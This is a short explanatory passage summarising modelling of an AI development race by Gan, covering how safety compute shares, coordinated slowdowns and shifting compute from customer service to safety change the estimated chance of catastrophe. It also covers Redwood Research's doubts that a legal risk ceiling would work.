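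In Gan's model of a race between three companies, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project as an illustration. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety, the chance would fall to 54%. A rule that slowed all three would reduce it to 4%, but the critical period of development would last 69 months instead of 18. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly slow down. These results depend heavily on the assumed danger and on how much companies want to win.

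AI companies can get computing power for safety research by temporarily reducing service to customers, instead of taking it from research on more capable models. In a scenario in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), doing this early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying development. Taking some computing power from capability research as well would lower the chance by at most one more percentage point, for the same loss of service to customers.

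Redwood Research doubts that a legal ceiling on risk would work as intended. It expects companies to impose risks high enough to shock regulators, and official assessments to understate those risks. If so, a ceiling wouldn't slow any company down until assessors could estimate the danger much better, which would take both technical research on testing and evaluators whom the companies can't dismiss.
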